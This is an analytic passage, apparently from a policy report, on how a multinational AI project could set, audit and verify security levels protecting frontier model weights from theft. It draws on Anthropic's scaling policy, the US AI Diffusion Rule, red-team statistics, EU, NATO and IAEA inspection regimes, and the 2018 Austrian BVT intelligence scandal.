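AI companies have tried to set that level according to what a model can do. Anthropic built its original policy of September 2023 on "if-then" commitments, under which it was to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights, if a model passed a capability threshold, such as scientific skill that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

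The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 is looser. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Three of its capability thresholds are directly relevant to theft.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plans | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
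| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Research projects aimed at unprecedented security | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on the most privileged insiders |

Anthropic considers the last threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The insiders it refers to include its chief executive.

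SL4 appears only in the industry column, and Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to what that column lists. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports the company's argument that some of the old commitments only make sense if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. The problem is worse for a joint project. Rival companies hold different models of similar ability, so one company's good security still protects something if another's is poor. Members of a joint project all hold the same weights, so one member's poor security can expose what the others are protecting.

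A treaty could therefore borrow Anthropic's thresholds, but it would need to make the recommended level binding on every holder and use more definite wording than "roughly in line with". The policy calls for a strong argument from the developer that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ widely on what counts as a strong argument. That flexibility is workable for companies, but it would invite disputes between governments over every borderline case.

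Under the policy, Anthropic would also set security against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and those inside it would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If members of a joint project trusted each other in this way, they would not need to defend against each other's spies. This is reasonable between two states that both have custody of a model, since neither needs to steal it. It is much less safe to trust a member with only hosted access, which has signed the same treaty but still has something to gain from stealing the weights. In either case, the project must still defend against the strongest states outside it, so trust among members may not lower the required level at all.

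### The American rule of January 2025

The United States once had a rule that tied the export of weights to the recipient's country and the security of its data centres. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, the month when companies were due to start complying with most of it. The main security conditions for weights weren't due until January 2026, so no data centre ever had to meet them. The rule therefore shows what officials thought reasonable but provides little evidence of whether it would have worked.

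The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights the developer hasn't published) trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The requirement applied to every destination and covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Such weights stayed subject to the rule after fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) or rounding.

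The bureau then sorted recipients mainly by where they, or their ultimate parent companies, had their headquarters.

| Recipient's headquarters | Treatment of controlled weights |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 listed partners | An exception from the licence, if the recipient met the security conditions |
| Most other countries | A licence application that officials would presume to deny |
| Macau and "countries of concern", including China | The same presumption, and no storage there under the exception |

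The partners were ten members of the European Union, along with Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All nine founders in MacAskill's proposal were partners, but the United Arab Emirates was not, nor were Poland and Luxembourg, which later helped found the European laboratory.

Bureau of Industry and Security officials gave two reasons for choosing these countries. Their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Stronger security can help a government meet the first condition but not the second, which concerns alliance and industry.

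Unlisted countries had two ways to get more AI chips, but neither changed the presumption of denial for weights. A company based in one of these countries could import many more chips if it gained "validated" status, which required it to pass security checks and its government to reach an arrangement with Washington. A government could also have its national allowance raised by up to 100% if it gave assurances about protecting chips. An entrant could pass the bureau's data-centre test and still have no good prospect of custody of weights, because the rule had no procedure for earning a place on the list.

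The conditions themselves were fairly concrete:

- The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High and several extra controls, with an accredited outside assessor confirming this every year.
- Server areas could have no windows, and the site needed roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and run a programme against insider threats.
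- Weights had to sit on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights.

The last condition required a narrow, well-defined interface, for example for running or fine-tuning the model, if the permitted data rate would let someone extract the weights within six months. Extracting a two-terabyte model in six months takes a rate of almost exactly one megabit per second. FedRAMP High is on RAND's SL4 list, but the bureau's list didn't include encryption of weights while in use or hardware limits on outgoing data. Overall, the conditions look closer to SL3 than to SL4.

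The rule also set rough tiers of access. It put no new restrictions on using a model through a programming interface. A validated operator could store controlled weights in an unlisted country only if a company from a listed country owned or operated the site and the site met the conditions above. Training a controlled model in an unlisted country needed the bureau's permission, but fine-tuning was allowed if it used no more than 25% of the original training operations. A joint project could use a similar cap to separate custody of the weights from the right to train them further. The percentage is easy to check against records of chip use, but it is a weak guide to danger because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.

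The 10²⁶ threshold has the same weakness. The bureau chose training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures. It did close one loophole, the use of a large unpublished model to write training data for a small one. If data from one such model accounted for more than a tenth of the small model's training, the large model's training operations counted towards the small model's total. Under that rule, founders who offered members a small model trained on data from their largest one might have found that both needed a licence. Anthropic's approach would depend on what the small model can do, which is closer to what the founders need to know but requires testing and leaves more room for argument.

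### Older models

The protection a model needs can fall over time. The AI Diffusion Rule excluded closed models that were no more capable than the best published one. Bureau of Industry and Security officials reasoned that nobody would bother to divert weights when something better was free to download. A closed model could therefore drop out of the controls once a model at least as capable was published.

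In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about four months. If the lag stays there, a thief who takes a new model gains about four months over someone who waits for the open equivalent. If outgoing data is limited to one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about six months, so the open equivalent would arrive about two months before the thief finished. But rounding the weights and copying from several enclaves at once could cut that time to under two weeks, so the short lag is no reason to relax the limits on a new model.

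The bureau had planned for a longer lag. It set chip allowances for validated companies in unlisted countries so that their clusters would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models needed.

The short lag between frontier and open models makes older models a poor reward. The founders might offer custody of last year's model to members that can't meet the security level for this year's, but an entrant could probably download an equally good open model without signing an agreement. The offer is attractive only during the few months before open models catch up, or if the founders' model does something that open models don't.

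The four-month figure should be treated with caution because it describes general ability. The bureau's exclusion also relied on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model could match the best open one on average and still be far better at designing pathogens. Before lowering a model's security level, the founders should compare the two on the dangerous abilities that determined that level. They should also check whether the old weights reveal training methods still in use. The lag could also grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing, or if the project kept its best models for its own research.

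Secure buildings and suitable chips take years to arrange, while any one model may be worth guarding for only months. An entrant would be foolish to build an SL4 site for one model. The investment makes sense if it brings a lasting right to each new model, which the founders would have to promise in advance.

### A worked ladder for an invented entrant

This example is invented, and its levels are only illustrative. A state has a data centre that meets SL3 and government offices with good ordinary security. The founders have three models and guard their own copies at the level each model requires.

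Model A is the newest and can do most of the work of an AI research team, so the founders require SL4 for its weights. Model B is smaller and weaker but still better than any public model. Tests show it is well short of the SL4 thresholds, so the founders require SL3. Model C is a year old, and open models match it on every dangerous ability the founders test, so the founders let any member hold its weights.

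| Form of access | Model A (SL4) | Model B (SL3) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a hosted model | Yes, with secure accounts | Yes, with secure accounts |
| Dedicated hosted copy | Yes, after checks on the users | Yes, after checks on the users |
| Sealed copy on its soil | No | Yes |
| Full custody | No | Yes |
| Custody with further training | No | Yes, up to 25% of the original training operations |

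The entrant takes a dedicated hosted copy of A and custody of B, and starts upgrading its data centre to SL4, which will take two years. Meanwhile, it trains B on its own scientific data. The founders test the result and find that it crosses one of the SL4 thresholds. The entrant can keep the original B in its SL3 building, but it must either move the new model to a founder's SL4 site and use it remotely, or delete it.

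About four months after A's release, an open model catches up with it on general benchmarks. The open model is still behind on biology, so A stays at SL4. After another five months the open model catches up there too, and the founders release A to any member that wants it, though by then the entrant has little use for it.

When the upgrade is finished, the entrant qualifies for custody of the founders' newest model if that model still requires SL4. If the founders have decided that it requires SL5, the entrant returns to hosted access, and the founders would need their own SL5 site to host the model.

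## Can an auditor establish that a data centre meets a level?

In the invented example, everyone agreed that the entrant's data centre met SL3. In practice, someone would have to establish that. RAND defines a level by the attackers a site would defeat, which an auditor can't observe directly. An auditor can only check the site's defences and see how they hold up against the attacks the testers try.

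### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Rules exist and staff know them | Whether staff follow them |
| Checks against a list of controls | Each listed defence is present and works | Routes to the weights that the list omits |
| Building inspection | Walls, doors, alarms and cables match the plans | Well-hidden devices and later changes |
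| Hardware sampling | The tested chips behave as specified | A few altered chips among thousands |
| Attestation | A known chip reports approved software | Chips that never report, and stolen signing keys |
| Red-team attacks | A way in exists, if the testers find one | Methods the testers lack |
| Continuous monitoring | Measured features of the site haven't changed | Anything the sensors don't measure |

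Documents and interviews are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to fake. They are still useful for finding contradictions, for example when a manual requires two people to approve a transfer but a technician describes approving one alone.

Auditors have an established method for checking controls. Under NIST's SP 800-53A, the companion guide to its catalogue of controls, an assessor examines records and equipment, interviews staff and tests mechanisms, then marks each requirement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". But many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft fills in some of these and leaves the rest to the site. For example, the site must test whether data can be smuggled out, but it chooses how often. A state could therefore pass a check against values it had picked itself, unless the founders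 filled in the blanks first.

The limit on outgoing data is one of the few high-level defences that an auditor can measure directly. The auditor sends data through each link as fast as the link allows and times the transfer. This test covers only the links the auditor knows about, so somebody also has to walk the building and trace the cables.

Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, a site following the SL5 draft tests a sample of them. The testers check that the host computer can't read the chip's protected memory, that the chip's attestations are valid and that it rejects unsigned code. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, using techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. Sampling works well for finding widespread faults, but a spy who can choose which chips to alter has good reason to alter only a few, which a sample is likely to miss. If inspectors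 examine 300 of a data centre's 10,000 chips at random and 100 have been altered, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 26% if ten are altered and 3% if only one is.

Attestation can cover every chip, at almost no cost per check. It proves that the holder of a particular signing key reported that a chip was running particular software. If the entrant's own government opened a chip and extracted the key, it could sign false reports. Attestation also provides no information about a machine that isn't on the founders' list, so it needs a trustworthy inventory.

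All this evidence goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. An auditor might review an organisation's general security once or twice a year, review it again after an incident or a major release, and use software to monitor settings continuously. The auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. At SL5, the network may have no outside connection, which rules out a live feed to inspectors abroad. They would have to read the logs on site or take them away on a drive.

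### How European banks are tested

Attacking a site is the most realistic way to examine it, and financial regulators have a developed scheme for doing this. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) in 2018 as a voluntary framework. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms chosen by their supervisors to undergo such tests, normally every three years, and the bank has revised TIBER-EU to match.

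A test begins with a small control team inside the firm. The staff who defend the systems do not know about the test. The control team identifies the firm's most important functions, such as payments, and sets "flags", the targets the testers should try to reach. A test manager from the supervising authority follows the work, and the authority approves the scope.

An outside intelligence provider then studies who would plausibly attack the firm, how, and what an attacker could learn about it in advance. The provider's report becomes a set of scenarios, which red-team testers act out against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so they can try the next defence instead of spending months on the first.

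Afterwards the defenders learn what happened, and both sides write reports and replay the attack together. The firm then draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses the testers found. The authority confirms in writing that the test followed the rules, which does not mean that the firm is secure. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on this document instead of ordering their own test.

A joint project could copy most of this. The flag could be a dummy file as large as the model, so that testers could try to get it out of the building without putting the real weights at risk. Mutual recognition of tests would be harder to copy, because European supervisors accept each other's tests under a common law that sets out who may test and how. Without a treaty that did the same, a founder would have little reason to accept a test arranged by an entrant's own agency.

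### What thirty failed attacks prove

Let q be the chance that one attack on the site succeeds. If the attacks are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. After n failures, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A site that has stopped all 30 test attacks could still fail to stop about 9.5% of attacks.

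| Test attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 67 | 4.4% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The yearly risk depends on how often attackers try as well as on the rate per attack. At 9.5% per attack, five serious attempts in a year would give a 39% chance of at least one theft. In the invented example of founders who would accept a joint risk of 10%, a fourth member needed a yearly risk below about 4.4%. To show this by testing, the site would have to withstand 67 test attacks if it faces one real attempt a year, and 333 if it faces five. Running 67 tests one after another, at 12 weeks each, would take more than 15 years.

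Even these figures are generous, because test attacks are rarely independent. If a team doesn't know how to break a certain kind of encryption device, trying thirty times won't help. Thirty attacks by one team may therefore be closer to one long attack, and the founders would learn more from several teams with different backgrounds. The site also changes between tests, if only because its owner fixes what the testers find.

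A single successful red-team attack, however, proves that a route exists and that anyone as skilled as the testers can use it. Red-team tests are therefore much better grounds for refusing a state than for admitting it.

### When the attackers are better than the testers

The 9.5% figure applies only to attackers like the testers. That restriction is tolerable at SL3, because twelve weeks of work by a professional team is roughly the scale of an OC3 operation. An OC4 operation can cost up to $10 million, so thirty tests that faithfully imitate one could cost up to $300 million. At OC5 budgets, thirty tests would cost up to $30 billion.

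A bigger obstacle than money is that a commercial tester can't use a method that only spy agencies have discovered. The founders' own agencies may have such methods, but they would be reluctant to use them in a test. The entrant might notice, then close the hole in its own systems and tell others, or keep the technique for its own use.

There isn't yet an agreed description of what a top-level test should involve. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible work in the field. They put specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both services, but the specifications are missing regardless of that commercial interest.

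The best available substitute is a leg-up, which assumes that the attacker has already succeeded at something. For example, the control team can give the testers full control of every host computer in an enclave and see whether the chips still protect the weights. The testers then don't need the secret method, and the test covers only what happens after someone has used it.

The approach suits SL4 particularly well because RAND asks for four independent layers of security there. Suppose testers attack each layer separately 30 times and never get through. For each layer, they can then be 95% confident that attacks would succeed at most 9.5% of the time. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all four is at most 0.095⁴, or about 0.008%, though the confidence falls to about 81% because all four estimates have to be right. An affordable number of attacks on the whole site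 could not establish a limit nearly this low. But if there is a 1% chance that one corrupt administrator or shared component opens all four layers, the true risk is about 1%, more than a hundred times higher. An auditor at SL4 should therefore spend much of the time looking for people and components that the layers share.

Years without a known theft offer limited reassurance, because a skilled thief may leave no trace. Suppose the founders believe there is a 20% chance that someone stole a site's weights last year, and that the site would have noticed 30% of such thefts. If the site noticed nothing, the chance of an undetected theft is 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%, only five points below the original estimate. At SL5, where the attackers are best at hiding, the site would notice a smaller share of thefts, so a clean record would lower the estimate even less.

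### Who signs under the SL5 draft

Someone has to declare that the evidence is good enough. Under the American intelligence rules for secure rooms, a government official accredits the room. Thiergart and colleagues adapt those rules for companies and give the job to the organisation's own chief security officer or the site's security manager, so the person who runs the defences may also certify the building.

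This makes some sense for a company preparing for threats that no law yet requires it to guard against. The security chief knows the site best, and the company loses most if the weights leak. It would not work for an entrant, whose security chief answers to the government that wants the weights. The founders also hold copies and have reasons to overlook faults at their own sites, so an outsider would need to accredit those sites as well.

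An international version would need to give accreditors the right to choose what they examine and to arrive at short notice, which the draft doesn't do. The draft's escort rule would also apply to accreditors, and the site logs everything an escorted visitor does. They could therefore see little without the host knowing, unless the treaty gave them a clearance equivalent to the top staff grade. The choice of certifying body matters too, but even an impartial body could establish little if the host controlled its visit.

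The founders would also have to decide what a certificate covers. The draft uses only some of the rules for secure rooms, and which ones apply depends on whether the site is guarding only against theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage and theft of research methods. Two accredited sites could therefore have quite different walls. A certificate would have to state the threats considered, the value chosen for each blank in the controls, and the changes that would make it lapse.

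### Grading the auditor's confidence

A certificate should also state how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for outside audits of frontier AI companies. These measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, whereas RAND's levels measure the strength of the defences. An auditor might be very sure that a site meets SL3, or have only weak evidence that it meets SL5.

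| Level | What the audit involves | What it can still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system, mostly trusting what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with interviews, internal records and some monitoring | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
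| AAL-3, high | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent verification by several teams, with unannounced inspections | Wholly new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment, and the paper calls them uncertain. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

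For a joint project, the most important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the organisation isn't actively deceiving anyone. That may be fair for a company that has invited the audit to reassure customers. But an entrant whose access to a frontier model depends on the result has a strong motive to hide faults, and a state has better means of hiding them than a company does. AAL-3 is the lowest level designed to catch most concealment. According to the paper, a very sceptical party would probably still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant to be "treaty-grade" and would include destructive tests on samples of hardware and rewards for whistleblowers.

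At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the site's owner, but an honest owner may still be mistaken about how a foreign spy service would get in. An audit costing several million dollars a year couldn't include a full-scale imitation of an OC4 operation, because a single operation can cost more than that. The founders of a joint project should therefore specify separately how much assurance they want about the host's honesty and which attacks they want the site to survive.

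Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings about one part of an organisation may not hold for the whole. For example, a company might guard its public service well but its stored weights poorly. They also list weights sent to a customer's data centre among the things an auditor might overlook. In a joint project, an auditor could similarly certify the entrant's main hall at SL4 without learning whether there is a backup copy of the weights in a ministry basement. To find such a copy, the auditor needs access to the whole organisation, including records of how it uses its computing power. If an organisation refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst, as financial auditors already may.

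### The auditor in the White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *US AI accord* (Kumari), each company is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. These controls concern what the models can do and whether they hack into systems without permission and, as Kumari describes them, don't cover the theft of weights.

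The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She heads a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her description matches the accord's terms.

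At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so the auditors could be hired a month before the standards are in place.

OpenAI has named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work as assessing whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't. Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. A project to audit the security of weights could learn from these arrangements, but a favourable report from any of the four firms would not show that a data centre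 can keep out spies.

### Is an audit report a map for attackers?

Giving auditors this kind of access creates a security risk, because a thorough report describes where the weights are, which defences protect them and where those defences are weak. A spy service might find it easier to steal the report than to study the site.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, treat outside access as a security risk in itself. They consulted 39 experts in a project that Google supported, and their seven categories of risk include theft of the model, stolen login details and access that outlasts the job. They studied private evaluators of models, not government inspectors, but stolen logins and lingering access could be just as serious a risk with inspectors. Their principles include giving people only the access they need and setting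 a date when it ends.

The usual reply is to control who reads the report and where. Inspectors can hold security clearances and work on monitored computers supplied by the site. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, much as companies use "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets before a merger. A joint project could keep the full report in a reading room at the site and let nobody remove a copy.

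This protects the documents better than the knowledge in them, because inspectors remember what they read, and in a joint project some of them may work for governments that spy on the host. The site could divide the work so that one inspector sees the building and another the chips. No inspector would then know the whole site's security, but none could spot a gap between the parts either. At least one lead auditor therefore has to see everything, and the founders and the entrant would have to agree on that person.

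The founders could also receive only a pass or a fail. Software can sometimes produce that result without showing anyone the underlying data. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried an evaluation system that protects each side's secrets, though only on small models outside normal service. A pass alone reveals little to a spy, but it also hides whether the site passed comfortably or barely, which founders who share their weights with the site will want to know.

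A fail reveals more than a pass, because spies learn from it that the site has a weakness. This does little harm if the entrant has not yet received any weights. The entrant can fix the fault and apply again, and any description of the fault will then be out of date, although details of the building's layout will stay accurate for decades. A site that fails a repeat inspection already has the weights, so its inspectors should at first tell the host and the founders privately, and the site should take the weights offline before anyone announces the result.

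## How can outsiders inspect a state's vetting and counter-intelligence?

A foreign spy service can infiltrate a data centre by controlling somebody in the government that protects it. A corrupt vetting officer can clear a spy to work there, a corrupt counter-intelligence officer can drop an investigation or warn the suspect, and a corrupt minister can replace the officials who would object. The site's chips, walls and network would still pass technical tests, so the founders would have to examine the state as well.

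### What an inspector would need to know

An inspector would start with the law, which determines whom the state must vet and which records the vetters may use. The inspector would ask whether the checks cover contractors and ministers' advisers as well as engineers, whether vetters can see police, bank and intelligence files, and who can overrule them. The inspector would also check what espionage law covers. If it punishes only the betrayal of the state's own secrets, prosecutors might struggle to convict an employee who sold weights belonging to the project.

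A state's practice can be much weaker than its law. The draft SL5 standard sets intervals for rechecking a company's staff, but rechecks achieve little if nobody ever fails them. Suppose a sound system would withdraw one clearance in every 200 rechecks. It would have about a 5% chance (0.995⁶⁰⁰) of making no withdrawals in 600 rechecks, so a clean record over that many would be suspicious. Over 60 rechecks the chance is 74%, so a clean record would mean almost nothing. An inspector therefore needs the number of rechecks as well as the number of withdrawals. A state that knows about this test can pass it by withdrawing clearances from a few people who were about to retire.

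Prosecutions are harder to interpret, because a state that has never prosecuted a spy may have none or may not be looking, and one that prosecutes several each year may be badly penetrated or good at catching them. An inspector can learn more from how each case came to light. If the state's own investigators found most of the known spies, its counter-intelligence works. If the tips came from allies and defectors, the state would probably have missed those spies on its own. The inspector should also check what changed after each case, since a scandal can lead to reform, as it did in Britain after Fuchs.

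A foreign government can gain access through a supplier without recruiting any official. To assess this risk, an inspector can use the work of the country's own auditors, who have legal powers that visitors lack. Their findings may even be in the press. Vindobona's *Court of Auditors Sounds the Alarm* reports that in some Austrian procurement procedures, according to the country's Court of Auditors, the authorities are not allowed to use intelligence findings to vet outside contractors. An Austrian agency might know that a bidder has links to a hostile intelligence service and still be unable to use that knowledge when vetting the firm. The auditors also warned about unvetted employees in sensitive areas and asked the government to change the law.

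### Four existing regimes

States already let outsiders examine how they protect secrets or dangerous materials. Four arrangements show how much they will accept.

| Regime | Who inspects | What they see | Who reads the report | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO surveys of members | NATO's Office of Security | National arrangements for protecting NATO secrets | The surveyed state and NATO's security officials | Recommendations, and allies may hold back their own secrets |
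| EU visits to outside states | A team acting for the EU | Rules, daily practice, clearance procedures and places that hold EU secrets | The Council's Security Committee and the inspected state | A lower limit on what the state may receive, or no release |
| US bilateral agreements | Security officials of each partner | The other partner's procedures, at first hand | The visiting government | The visiting government may refuse to share |
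| International Atomic Energy Agency missions | Experts from several countries, at the host's request | Nuclear security law, its regulator and selected sites | The host, unless it chooses to publish | Advice, and a follow-up mission if the host wants one |

The EU's regime comes closest to a test that a state must pass before it receives secrets. Under Decision 2013/488/EU (Council of the European Union, 2013), a team normally visits the receiving state before the EU releases classified information under a long-term agreement. The team examines the state's laws, how it organises security, the measures actually in place and the procedures for granting security clearances. This regime is especially relevant to a joint project because the inspection covers vetting itself.

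The team's report goes to the Security Committee, which decides the highest grade of information the state may receive. EU secrets have four grades, from restricted to top secret. The committee can set separate limits for paper and electronic exchange, and attach conditions. A state whose security system is too undeveloped for a full agreement can usually receive restricted information under a simpler arrangement. A joint project would need a similar scheme of graded access, although leaked weights would do more damage than a leaked document.

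The inspected state has a good deal of control over the visit. The Council of the European Union requires the inspection team to agree the dates and detailed programme with its hosts. The team "should have access to any location" that handles EU classified information, but this doesn't extend to every office that vets people or does counter-intelligence work. The inspected body's own security managers supply much of the information for the inspectors' checklist, which can save the team weeks of work but also lets a dishonest manager mislead it.

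The EU treats its members more gently than outside states. Its Security Committee receives every report on an outside state, and a follow-up visit checks any corrections. A member's security authority can ask the EU not to circulate the report on its own country. It also checks the draft for errors and for any information classified above the restricted grade. The report on a member therefore can't describe a weakness that is itself classified above that grade, such as a suspected spy in the vetting office. If a joint project copied these rules, its founders could hide their own failures from the states they were assessing for entry.

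If a visit isn't possible before the agreement's detailed arrangements are made, the Security Committee can instead rely on a report officials compile from available information. For an exceptional release, member states' ambassadors can approve the transfer even if the committee advises against it. These exceptions make sense for a document needed urgently in a crisis, but they would be dangerous for model weights, which nobody could recall after the emergency.

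The Council amended these rules in *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1540* (2025). By November 2025, its officials had a final text of a wider revision, the *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025). The details may have changed since, so a joint project should start from the version in force.

NATO relies more on its members to inspect themselves. Its members signed a security agreement in Brussels on 6 March 1997, and document C-M(2002)49, revised in November 2020, sets out the alliance's detailed policy. Each member's national security authority clears people and inspects the institutions that hold NATO secrets. The Office of Security, part of NATO's headquarters staff, periodically surveys these national systems, but the policy sets no automatic penalty for a poor result. A new member has to accept the rules as they stand. Finland joined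 in April 2023, and that August a government decree on information security, *Valtioneuvoston asetus tietoturvallisuudesta* (2023), put the agreement and the revised policy into effect in Finnish law.

This arrangement depends heavily on the national authority being loyal. In 2009, an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm of treason for spying for Russia. He had headed the security department of Estonia's defence ministry, where his responsibilities included protecting NATO's secrets. An inspector who asked the responsible official how Estonia guarded those secrets would have got the answer from Simm.

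US agreements with individual partners typically let each side's security officials visit the other, after consultation, to see how it protects shared secrets and whether the two systems are reasonably comparable. US disclosure policy also requires a recipient to be able and willing to protect American secrets about as well as the United States does. American officials judge whether a recipient meets this standard, and they can use intelligence they never show the partner. Reciprocal visits could make inspection easier for an entrant to accept, particularly if the founders' own vetting had failed in the past.

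The International Atomic Energy Agency asks the least of states. Its International Physical Protection Advisory Service sends experts to review how a country guards nuclear material against theft and sabotage, including by insiders. These missions are separate from the agency's safeguards inspections, which check whether a state is diverting material to weapons. The host requests the mission, agrees its scope and receives a confidential report, though some governments have published edited versions. A government can invite criticism because no other state has to act on it. If the report determined access to a frontier model, the government would have reason to show the experts only its best sites. A joint project could still use such missions to help a state prepare to join, as long as the founders didn't see the results.

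### What happened in Austria

Austria provides a rare public record of one group of security services inspecting another. On 28 February 2018, Austrian police raided the headquarters of the country's domestic intelligence service, the BVT, and took large amounts of data. The interior minister was Herbert Kickl of the far-right Freedom Party, which had entered government about ten weeks earlier. Partner services worried about the party's closeness to Russia and about what had happened to the secrets they had shared.

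Foreign partner services acted against the BVT, Austria's domestic intelligence agency, without waiting for an inspection. In November 2018 an Austrian newspaper published a document showing that Finland's service did not want to share counter-intelligence information with the BVT. By April 2019 the press had reported that British and Dutch agencies were heavily restricting what they sent. The Club de Berne, an informal forum of European domestic security services, put off the BVT's participation in its working groups.

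The Club also sent a review team, which visited the headquarters in Vienna on 13 February 2019. MI5, Britain's domestic service, supplied the leader, the coordinator and the building security expert. A Latvian service supplied the computer security expert, and the Swiss and German services covered personnel security. The newspaper *Österreich* published the team's secret 25-page report on 11 November.

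The reviewers found that the BVT ran a single internal network, which was connected to the internet and had not been approved for classified information of any grade. According to *Secret document* (2019), it was also linked to Poseidon, the network Club members use for messages and calls. As about:intel describes the findings, even moderately talented hackers could have got into Poseidon through the BVT, so the weakness in one member's office put all of them at risk.

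Someone could open the building's upper windows and fire doors without setting off an alarm, and two people watched about a hundred cameras on two screens. Staff could take phones and laptops into areas where they handled documents classified up to secret. One of the BVT's four antivirus programs came from Kaspersky, a Russian company whose software Dutch agencies had decided in 2018 to remove for fear of espionage.

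The reviewers found that the BVT rechecked its employees every three years and could in theory withdraw a clearance, but had never done so. Employees could also travel to countries with aggressive spy services without reporting it. According to Statewatch's *Secret document*, the reviewers told the service to make sure that "extremist organisations" did not infiltrate it.

The case shows that outside experts can find a great deal, even in an intelligence service and without a treaty right of entry. But most of what they found was visible in the building or written in the rules, and it did not establish whether anyone inside was working for Russia. German police pursued that question separately and, according to Bloomberg News (2021), wrote to Austria in October 2019 about allegations that two of its agents, by then no longer active, had passed sensitive information to Moscow. Austrian officials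 replied a few weeks later that they had no indication of intelligence leaking to foreign services.

The reply may have been honest, but it does not establish whether there was a spy. A government could send the same letter if it was hiding a spy, had failed to notice one or had none.

In POLITICO's *Putin hijacked Austria’s spy service. Now he’s going after its government*, intelligence officials say new evidence suggests that the raid was part of an operation led from Moscow. They believe it was meant to discredit the BVT so that Austria would rebuild the service under leaders the Kremlin could influence. Austria eventually closed the BVT and set up a new service. No court has established the officials' claims, but if they are right, the partners' loss of trust was one of the operation's goals. An enemy could similarly stage a scandal to make the founders expel an entrant. The founders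 should therefore find out who caused a security failure before they decide how to respond.

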